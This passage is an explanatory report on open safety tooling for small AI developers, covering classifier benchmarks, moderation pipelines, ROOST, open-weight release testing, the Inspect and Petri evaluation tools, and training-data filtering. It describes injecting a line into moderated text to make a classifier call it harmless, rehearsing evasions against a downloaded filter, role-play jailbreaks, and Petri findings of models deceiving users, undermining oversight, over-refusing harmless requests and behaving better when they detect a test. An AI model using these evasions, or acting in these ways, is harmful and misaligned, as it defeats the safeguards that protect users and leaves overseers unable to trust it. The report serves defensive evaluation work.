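| gpt-oss-120b, the model before safety training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

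A score of 46.3% can reflect high accuracy on individual policies. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. For a small developer, it matters more that the 20b model did about as well as the 120b model on the public sets, because it has less than a fifth as many parameters and answers faster. The 120b model needs an H100, an expensive data center chip.

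OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than the model, especially on complex risks, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computing power. It also warns that the model can make things up in its written reasoning, so developers shouldn't treat that reasoning as proof that the model followed the policy.

In another test in OpenAI's report, a system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message tried to trick it into saying it. The 20b model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% before its safety training. OpenAI considers this less important because the models aren't meant to talk to users, but the result deserves more attention. A moderator puts the text to be checked in the user message, so a user could add a line telling the classifier to call the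 text harmless. The test doesn't measure this trick directly, so a developer should try it before relying on the model.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the classifier on 1,000 AI-written conversations. Models had to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. Some policies contained only separate rules, others added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the rules through invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data.

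| Type of policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The classifier almost never applied a full policy with exceptions correctly. But when someone first matched the exceptions to their rules and then asked about one rule at a time, it did better than GPT-5.5 had done. This costs more because each rule needs its own check, and those policies averaged 29 rules. The scoring is also stricter than most filters need, since a filter can block a message without naming every rule the message breaks. Even so, a small developer should probably write several short policies with few exceptions rather than one long policy.

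Reasoning may not be worth the extra computation when a classifier's rules never change. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained comparable classifiers with and without reasoning and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. The version that only gave labels also caught far more harmful items when false alarms had to be rare. Na suspects that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

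### Classifiers from Meta, Google, Nvidia and Alibaba

Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard come with fixed categories of harm. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labeled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers. Nvidia's Nemotron classifiers are closer to gpt-oss-safeguard, because users can define their own categories. One of them, built on Google's Gemma 3, checks images as well as text, while gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text.

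*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared three of these families on toxic prompts in many languages. Its F1 scores, out of 100, were:

| Classifier | English | Average of all languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 37.6 | 41.7 |
| ShieldGemma (27 billion) | 76.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion, strict setting) | 91.5 | 84.8 |

*OpenGuardrails* presents a rival product, but that is no obvious reason for bias toward Alibaba over Meta. Llama Guard may have scored low partly because its categories don't match the insults in this test. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that dedicated classifiers raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but can miss more harms outside those they were built for. A developer should therefore read a classifier's list of categories before choosing it by its score.

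Small versions seem to lose the most outside English. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports that on a set of 100 simple harmful prompts, the smallest Llama Guard 3 scored 99 in English and 76 in Bengali, while the 8-billion-parameter version fell only to 95. The set had no harmless prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms. High precision can also mislead. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several classifiers had high precision in other languages only because they flagged so little.

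OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages by having it answer knowledge questions as a chatbot, so the results reveal little about how well it applies a policy to a message in Yoruba. On *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, the 20b model scored an F1 of 97 in English, while Llama Guard 3 and an Nvidia classifier got only modest scores. The paper warns that English results are "a deceptive ceiling" for languages with less training data.

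The te reo Māori broadcaster would need to run its own test, and it could also write local knowledge into the policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding assistants from leaking company secrets. A rule listing Korean markings for restricted documents improved the filter more than any other change. The Polish project shows that local training data can also help. On real user prompts, 78% of what its smaller classifier flagged was harmful, compared with 32% for a Polish classifier of the same size trained partly on translated examples. Wróbel and colleagues ran this comparison on their own product, though.

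### A million requests a day

Harmful requests are rare, so even a good filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A fast filter flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. A slower model then checks the flagged requests and keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
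|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the fast filter | 95 | 9,999 |
| Still flagged after the slower model | about 86 | about 200 |

If b is the share of requests that are harmful, r the filter's recall and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

This comes to less than 1% for the fast filter. After the slower model, it is about 30%.

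If a moderator needs two minutes per request, reviewing everything the fast filter flags would take about 336 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If the slower model checks those requests first, the moderators' review takes less than ten hours a day, which two people could manage. The slower model reads only about 1% of the traffic, so it costs much less to run than if it read everything. Using the slower model alone would produce nearly 20,000 false alarms, because its 2% false-alarm rate would apply to all requests.

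These numbers depend on each stage's rates holding for the requests that reach it. That is optimistic for the slower model, because a harmless request that the filter wrongly flags is likely to be wrongly flagged by other models too. If the slower model flagged 20% of these harmless requests instead of 2%, the moderators would have about 2,000 false alarms to review and need nearly nine full shifts. The developer should measure the slower model's rates on requests that the filter has already flagged.

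The fast filter's rates are also optimistic. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on prompts about finance, medicine and law. Llama Guard 3 caught only 35.5% of the harmful prompts when set to give false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. In the example, that catch rate would leave about 32 harmful requests for the moderators to find instead of 86.

Setting a classifier to raise fewer false alarms also makes it miss more harmful prompts. When Wróbel and colleagues raised the threshold at which their smaller classifier flags a text as criminal, false alarms on real prompts fell from 1.2% to 0.63%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught in a test made up mostly of crime-related prompts fell from 70% to 56%. A service that screens for biological weapons should accept more false alarms than one that screens for swearing.

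OpenAI itself uses small classifiers to pick out conversations about subjects such as biology and self-harm, then has Safety Reasoner examine them. According to OpenAI's 2025 announcement, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing in some recent launches, which few small developers could afford.

A small service may not need a second model. With 1,000 daily requests and the same rates, the fast filter would raise about ten false alarms a day, which one person could check in 20 minutes. But a harmful request would arrive only about once every ten days, and a reviewer can easily stop paying attention when nearly every alarm is false.

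### What ROOST provides

Somebody also has to queue flagged requests, record decisions and suspend accounts, and ROOST gives away software for this. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed the nonprofit, which launched in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris. François, ROOST's president, put its initial funding at $28 million in *Launching ROOST*. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists the Knight Foundation, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face among the nonprofit's partners.

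ROOST's two main programs began as private products. Discord donated Osprey, which runs rules on events such as logins and posts. ROOST acquired Coop, a console where moderators review flagged material, from the company Cove (François 2025, *ROOST in Review*). An AI company could use Osprey to suspend any account that its classifier flags five times in an hour, then have a person check the suspension in Coop. The two programs did not yet exchange data when Coop 1.0 came out in June 2026, so a company using both would have had to connect them itself.

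The ROOST Model Community collects open classifiers and advice on using them. Several of the newer classifiers suit the fast stage. Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B accepts a long policy but returns only a one-token verdict, and ROOST measured response times of under a second. Mistral's Shieldstral runs on a single consumer graphics card. The user gives it a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and it returns the probability that the answer is yes.

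A classifier of this kind is only as good as the policy it receives, and many small teams have never written one. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of teen-safety policies through ROOST, formatted so that developers can paste them into gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover six subjects:

- graphic violence
- explicit sexual material
- body ideals and habits that could harm teenagers
- stunts and challenges that could injure someone
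- roleplay that is romantic or violent
- products and services with a minimum age

Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, two organizations concerned with children and technology, advised on the teen safety policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls them a starting point and encourages developers to adapt and translate them. The Christchurch Call Foundation has contributed a policy on terrorist and violent extremist content. These shared policies may help small developers as much as the models do, because they contain expert judgment that a two-person team can't easily get elsewhere.

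Choosing between the classifiers is still difficult. Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a classifier can score well on a test because the judgment it learned in training happens to match the test's rules, then fail when a user's rules differ. In November 2026, ROOST announced independent research on the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material, which should produce a practical guide to evaluating them.

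### Who uses the tools

The best-documented user of Osprey is Bluesky, a social network that had about 39 million users in September 2025. ROOST (2026) reports that Osprey processes more than 45 million events a day there and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions. One rule, which catches accounts that advertise T-shirts, labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a high-risk country and links to a known spam site. Safety analysts can now change rules without an engineer, and they write 22 rules a month, up from 13. Bluesky also expects to save about $70,000 a year on data storage.

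At least one smaller company, the messaging platform Kyodo, uses Coop. Its chief executive says Coop has transformed how the company protects children. Another company, unnamed, estimates that Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95% (ROOST's *Coop 1.0*). Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* counts more than 360 million users across the platforms that use open safety tools. That figure presumably includes the users of Discord, which built Osprey, so it doesn't show how many small companies have benefited.

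All of this evidence comes from ROOST, its backers or its users, and most of it concerns efficiency. Nobody has published a comparison of how much abuse reached people before and after a platform adopted the tools. Bluesky and Kyodo are social platforms, not AI developers. Hugging Face showed 5,595 downloads of the 120b version of gpt-oss-safeguard in the month to late August 2026, but downloads don't show how many people the model protects, since one may be only an experiment and another can protect millions. Companies tried the classifier with OpenAI's help at a child-safety hackathon in 2026 (Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026)), but there is little public evidence of small AI developers using it every day.

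Free-riding does little harm here, because another download costs ROOST almost nothing. Discord also benefits from other users' improvements, because it runs the same version of Osprey that it gives away. But Discord's engineers spent months separating Osprey from the company's internal systems before they could release it, and someone has to keep maintaining it. A company that only wanted outside improvements might decide that this was too much work.

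### Attackers, censors and people who switch the filter off

An attacker who downloads a classifier can test reworded requests on it privately until one gets through, then send that version to a service that uses the same classifier. If the company keeps its classifier private, the attacker has to test requests on the live service, where the company can notice the failed attempts and close the account. *PolicyGuard* acknowledges the related risk that someone who knows how a policy is structured might be able to evade it.

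François replies that, on safety, "openness isn't the poison, it's the antidote". Outsiders can find a public classifier's flaws and help fix them, and users can inspect the model used to judge them. This is only partly convincing, since an attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while a small developer may take months to install the fix. A better defense is that the classifier's verdict also depends on the policy, so an attacker can't predict it from the model alone. A developer that rewrites a shared policy and keeps its version private makes attackers' practice runs less reliable. The developer can also add a second classifier and watch for accounts that are flagged repeatedly.

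For a small developer, a public filter is clearly better than none, because most people who misuse a chatbot won't first practice evading a copy of its filter. But if a frontier developer publishes the exact filter it uses on its strongest model, it gains little extra protection, since it already has the filter, and it helps attackers prepare.

Users of the classifier write their own policies, so a forum could use it to enforce a ban on cheating in games, and a government could use it to censor criticism of its leaders across millions of posts. OpenAI attaches a usage policy to the model, but its *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that the company cannot revoke access once the weights are out. ROOST presents this permanence as a benefit, describing the classifier as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back" (ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure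 and transparency*). Small platforms would keep access even if the supplier changed its mind, but so would censors.

Governments that censor the internet could already use ordinary open models or pay people to label examples, so the release gives them convenience more than a new ability. However, in OpenAI's own test, the classifier followed written policies considerably better than the general model it came from. If every platform instead had to use a classifier with built-in rules, a few American and Chinese companies would decide what counts as harmful for everyone else.

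Like any separate filter, gpt-oss-safeguard helps mainly with services that a company hosts, because anyone who runs a downloaded chatbot can leave the filter out. An open-weight builder can still use a classifier to screen its training data before release, as Mistral does with Shieldstral, and the effect stays in the weights.

### What OpenAI keeps back

OpenAI has released the model but not the rules and examples that guide its own safety systems, as Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* points out. The teen-safety policies draw on OpenAI's experience, but the company says they do not include all of its internal policies or safeguards. It has also kept Safety Reasoner private, which beat both public models in the test with several policies. ROOST described the release as a chance to study a moderation model currently in use, while OpenAI more cautiously called it an open implementation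 of its internal approach.

The gap matters most for the worst dangers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without any additional biological or cybersecurity data, and the policies it has shared cover teen safety but not biology. A small developer that wants to block dangerous biology questions has to decide alone how to tell them from ordinary science, the task for which it most needs a frontier developer's experts.

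OpenAI has good reasons to hold some of this back. A precise policy on biological weapons would be an information hazard because it would have to describe which steps are dangerous. Examples from real conversations could expose users' private lives, and publishing the internal filter would let attackers test attacks against ChatGPT's defenses. Some of the material is probably also commercially valuable, because it took years of expert work to produce. None of these reasons applies very strongly to everyday subjects such as fraud or harassment, where OpenAI could publish more of its policies at little risk.

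For biology, OpenAI could run its stronger classifier as a service for small developers, as it already does with simpler classifiers through its Moderation API. Developers would send messages and get back labels, without seeing the policy. They would have to share their users' messages with OpenAI, which some companies can't do. But anyone who used the service to rehearse an attack would leave a record that OpenAI could act on.

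## Safety testing of an open-weight release

Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the filter that came with it, so an open-weight builder has to find out what the model can do before publishing the weights. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first open-weight model, followed by a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The lab then explained how it had decided that both were safe enough to release.

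### How Thinking Machines tested its models

Because neither model was among the most capable available, Thinking Machines mainly assessed whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether they would make harmful abilities easier to use, since both accept images and audio as well as text and anyone can customize them.

The company's own staff ran three sets of tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second consisted of direct requests for harmful content and harmful tasks for AI agents. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect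 score.

Four outside organizations then tested Inkling before its release.

| Organization | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Answers that broke the company's own rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, for instance in conversations about suicide or eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
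| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could recognize a test |

Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to estimate the most harm an attacker could do with them, and it credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of study. If a model declines to explain how to make a toxin, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. A version trained to comply gives the best answer it can, which an expert can grade.

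An attacker could go further by training the model on specialist texts or letting it practice hacking until it improves. Testers can do the same, but they need more computing power and expert help, and they may stop before the model reaches its limit. A worst-case study therefore shows the least that a skilled attacker could achieve, and one with more time or better data might achieve more.

### What the results show

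In all three sets of internal tests, both models performed in line with other open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that the model was well below the frontier in the abilities it would need to escape human control.

The company published no scores for its tests of dangerous abilities, so outsiders can't check how close the models came to the most dangerous open ones. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) said the model card was much shorter than the ones American AI companies usually publish.

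It did publish results from two public tests of refusals. FORTRESS mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones, and StrongREJECT contains only requests that a model should refuse. The table combines scores from the Inkling card and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | FORTRESS, dangerous requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
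|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

StrongREJECT is no longer very useful for comparing models, because all 17 models in the two cards scored above 97%. FORTRESS separates them better and also shows a drawback of caution, since Claude Fable 5 did best on dangerous requests but worst on harmless ones. However, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Inkling-Small on FORTRESS's dangerous requests, yet GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's hacking and biology tests. A small developer that looked only at FORTRESS could badly overestimate GLM-5.2's safeguards.

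The cards acknowledge that both models sometimes comply when a user disguises a harmful request as role-play or asks indirectly. Thinking Machines considers this normal for open-weight models and advises developers to add a filter such as Llama Guard. Developers should test the filter first, since Llama Guard did poorly on toxic prompts in the *OpenGuardrails* comparison.

### How "no added risk" can add up

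Meta used a similar standard two months earlier. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justified releasing a coding model's weights by finding that the model posed no frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". This standard is looser than Thinking Machines' because the AI ecosystem could include closed models, whose developers can still filter requests and ban users.

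If every builder strictly followed Thinking Machines' version of the standard, open models would never become more dangerous, because no new model could exceed the most dangerous one available. But a single builder that ignores the standard and releases a more dangerous model raises the limit for everyone else. Inkling came out in July, and in August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which built working attacks on Firefox in Epoch's experiment. From then on, Thinking Machines could have released a model with the same ability and correctly said that it added no risk.

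The limit can also rise when everyone follows the standard, because each builder has to decide how large an increase is "material". Suppose each release may be more dangerous than the previous one by a fraction m. If the danger starts at D₀, then after n releases it can reach

D = D₀(1 + m)ⁿ

If m is 5%, the danger doubles after about 15 releases, although no builder ever added more than 5%.

Tests often can't detect increases this small. If two models each answer n questions, and each gets a share p right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

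√(2p(1 − p)/n)

If a new model and the model it is compared with each answer about half of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 percentage points. The new model would have to score about 14 points higher before testers could be reasonably confident that it was better. With the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, testers could detect a gap of about 8 points, but they would need nearly 800 questions to detect a 5-point gap.

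One solution is to compare every new model with the same older one, such as the most dangerous open model of July 2026. Another is to set a fixed limit, such as never releasing a model that can break into a company network unaided. Either rule would sometimes make a careful builder hold back a model even though attackers could download an equally dangerous one elsewhere, so holding it back would achieve little. Comparing a model with what is already available is therefore reasonable for a single release, but it's a poor rule for the whole industry.

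Thinking Machines has a better reason for letting the limit change, which is that a model too dangerous to release today may become safe to release once defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit. But the company hasn't decided how to measure whether defenders are ready, or which findings should stop a release. It plans to publish a more detailed framework.

### What a poorer developer could copy

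The easiest practice to copy is finishing tests on a model before releasing its weights. When Thinking Machines released Inkling, it held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing them, and any volunteer project can do the same. A project can also write its own pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, which is especially useful in a language that large companies don't test.

The fine-tuning study is harder to copy. Running the full version of Inkling takes eight Nvidia B300 data center chips, and fine-tuning usually needs more memory than running a model. Most volunteer projects build much smaller models, though, and a compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on one B300. The free Safety Gap Toolkit can help with such a study. Thinking Machines also planned grants for safety work on Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, so recipients wouldn't have to buy hardware.

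Most small developers can't afford four outside test teams. A project that can pay for only one should choose it based on what its model might do. A coding model probably needs a team like FAR.AI, while a chatbot for teenagers needs a team that understands self-harm.

A developer that adapts Inkling instead of training its own model can start from Thinking Machines' test results. It still has to repeat some tests, because fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Thinking Machines tells these developers to run their own evaluations for their use, language and users.

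### Testing with Inspect

The UK's AISI has given away much of the software a small developer would need to test a model's safety. In May 2024 it released Inspect, which runs evaluations on almost any model. The owner of a tutoring app could use it, for example, to test whether a model will teach pupils to make poisons.

1. The owner writes a dataset, for example 50 questions, each with a note on whether the model should answer or refuse.
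2. A "solver" puts each question to the model. A simple solver asks once, while others continue the conversation or let the model use tools.
3. A "scorer" compares each response with the note. It can look for an exact match when the answer is a single word, but for longer answers it usually asks another model to grade them.
4. Inspect saves every question, response and score, so the owner can check the grading and repeat the test on the next version.

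A developer can use ready-made tests instead of writing its own questions. Inspect Evals, a companion collection, contains more than 200 tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behavior, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

The software is free, so the main cost is computing. Asking a model 50 short questions costs very little. A test that has an agent work for hours, such as AISI's simulated network attack, costs much more, and testers need to run it several times because results vary.

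Complicated tests also need skilled staff. If a model writes attack code during a test, someone has to keep that code off the internet, and the July break-in at Hugging Face showed what can happen when it gets out. AISI's playbook explains how to isolate such tests, control spending and host large models. The best-known users of Inspect are specialists. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own testing software, because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. This is good evidence that Inspect saves experts time, but not that a two-person team can use it well.

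UK AISI still publishes Inspect and released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on September 26. More than 240 people have contributed code. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also works on it. The ready-made tests have their own maintainers, who check contributed tests and improve them when users report problems. According to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, the maintainers do some other work, such as developing best practices, when they have time.

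### Testing with Petri

A fixed list of questions can miss problems that appear only in a long conversation. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to search for these automatically. It uses three models, and a test runs as follows:

1. The tester writes a short starting instruction, such as "see whether the model will help an accountant hide a fraud".
2. An "auditor" model invents the details and plays the accountant.
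3. The "target", which is the model under test, replies, and the auditor chooses its next message in response.
4. A "judge" model reads the finished conversation and scores it for problems such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests.
5. The tester reads the worst conversations and decides whether the problems are real.

Anthropic's *Petri* describes the tool's first published run, which tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions. The run found models that deceived users, undermined human oversight and helped with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios.

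The cost depends heavily on the length of the conversations, because the auditor and the target each reread everything so far before they reply. If a conversation has T turns and each adds k tokens, each of the two models reads about

k · T(T + 1)/2

tokens. Suppose a developer runs all 111 instructions for 30 turns of 500 tokens each, with models that cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The whole run, including the judge, would cost about $185. Cutting the conversations to 15 turns would reduce this to about $55, but might miss problems that develop slowly.

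A target model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Petri's third version has an add-on, Dish, that runs the test with the instructions and surrounding software the model would have in real use. Anthropic has handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs so that no AI company controls it, which should make other developers more willing to trust its results.

Petri measures how a model tends to behave, not how well it can answer questions about viruses. An attacker can change those tendencies by fine-tuning a downloaded copy. Petri is therefore most useful to an open-weight builder for protecting ordinary users. The builder needs other tests to measure how much the model could help an attacker.

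### Why the most dangerous tests stay private

A good test of weapons knowledge needs questions that challenge experts, along with an answer key. Publishing both would give an attacker a study guide. A small developer can't safely hold such a test without good security, and may not have a biologist to interpret the results.

A trusted body can run the test instead. An open-weight builder would give it the unreleased weights, and the body would test the model on its own machines, both as built and with the refusals removed. It would report the scores alongside those of well-known models, without showing the builder any questions. This is harder with companies that want to keep their models secret, because if a company only lets the body send questions over the internet, the questions end up on the company's machines.

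A builder could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it plans to release. To prevent this, the body could publish a hash of the files it tested, so that anyone who downloaded the model could check that the files match. An ordinary hash works well because it would reveal even a tiny change to the weights.

Governments already test open-weight models. For example, AISI and CAISI have published results for GLM-5.2. Such results help defenders prepare, but they help the builder only if it receives them before releasing the weights.

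A testing body also has to be free to report what it finds. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. The extent of the pause is unclear, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out that month. A small developer would be safer relying on a body that has promised in writing to return its results.

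### When a model has already seen the questions

Keeping questions private also stops models from learning the answers in training. If a model has memorized a share q of the questions, and would get a share a of the others right, its score is

s = q + (1 − q) · a

Suppose an existing open model has memorized the solutions to half of a set of hacking problems and can solve 40% of the rest. It scores 70%. A new model that has seen none of the problems scores 60%. A builder that compares the two scores would conclude that the new model adds no risk, although it is much better at solving problems it hasn't seen.

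Memorization can make a model look safer than it is on a test of refusals. A developer that trains its model to refuse the exact prompts in a public test gets a high score, but the model may still comply when someone rephrases them. This could partly explain why every model does so well on StrongREJECT, though models may also have become better at refusing blatant requests.

In a LessWrong comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by more on private questions than on public ones, which suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities relative to closed ones. Models can also look up answers during a test. When Thinking Machines tested coding skills, it gave a score of zero to any attempt in which a model had found the solution online. A small developer can guard against these problems with fairly little work by writing a few dozen new questions and checking whether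 the model does much worse on them than on the public ones.

### The American framework that few developers have seen

The US government has been building its own private tests. The executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to decide which scores would make a model a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models before release.

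The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the final version with invited companies, and most of what the public knows comes from leaks about that meeting.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's employees have only limited use of it.

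The White House AI framework leaves out open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed this with three people familiar with the policy. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies were also generally absent from the discussions. However, Meta and Nvidia, two of the largest companies, both release open models and attended the August meeting.

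The exemption could help open-weight builders, because they face fewer obligations than their competitors. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

The exemption also keeps the government's best tests from the builders that most need them. OpenAI has many testers and can fix a hosted model later, but an open-weight builder has to catch problems before release. The government could offer these builders the same classified tests and return only the scores, with no obligation beyond keeping the weights secure until the review ended. Chinese companies would be unlikely to accept, but American builders might.

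### The arguments over secrecy

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. There are good reasons to classify the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train a model on them, and one that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. A hostile government could also learn from the tests which attacks American officials fear most.

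These reasons apply much less to the rules. The government could keep the tests secret and still publish which kinds of models it reviews, how to apply, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result. The executive order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. Still, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

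On September 9, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality. The groups argue that sharing the rest only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could entrench those companies' models. They also want Congress to see the framework while it writes its own rules.

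Secrecy could make the framework less effective, because developers may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1 (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The administration later refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

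## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

If tests show that an unreleased open-weight model can supply too much information about dangerous viruses, its builder has few good options. It can train the model to refuse, but users can undo that by fine-tuning. It can withhold the model, but then it loses what it spent on training. A builder that removes the dangerous material from the data before training is in a better position, because the model never learns it and every downloaded copy lacks that knowledge too.

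### How the filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known public test of this idea. The researchers came mostly from EleutherAI and AISI. To avoid handling real weapons information, they used a substitute called WMDP, which includes 24,453 fairly harmless biology papers related to biological threats. Their filter applies a list of terms, then a classifier.

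1. Meta's Llama 3.3 model read 15,231 of the papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After further checks, the team had a list of 6,178 terms.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, ModernBERT, read the rest in chunks. If any chunk scored above about 1% for risk, the program removed the whole document.

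The terms include "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so a newspaper article about vaccination could easily reach the classifier. To help it recognize the subject outside scientific journals, the team trained it on 198,184 documents, including papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles.

The team also tried a cruder version that skips the classifier and removes every document with two listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. On a test set, the list caught 98% of the risky documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were risky.

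### What the models still knew

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion, included extra scientific text. The team replaced the documents it removed, so every model had the same amount of training.

A model could score 46% on the original WMDP test by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used 868 multiple-choice questions that other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. In a second test of 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25% on either test.

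| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

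Filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on the first test, perhaps because models can still rule out implausible answers. On the second test, it lowered the models' scores to chance. General ability barely changed. The largest loss on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, was 1.8 percentage points.

The fullest version of the filter added 0.83% to the calculations needed for training, but a larger share to the chip time. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train one model. The chips were probably idle for much of that time, but a small developer renting them would still have to pay for it. At $4 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $11,500, and the developer could reuse the filtered data for later models.

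### How much fine-tuning it withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, whereas protections added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly disabled a rival method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful text. The Wikipedia result matters to small developers because they often fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

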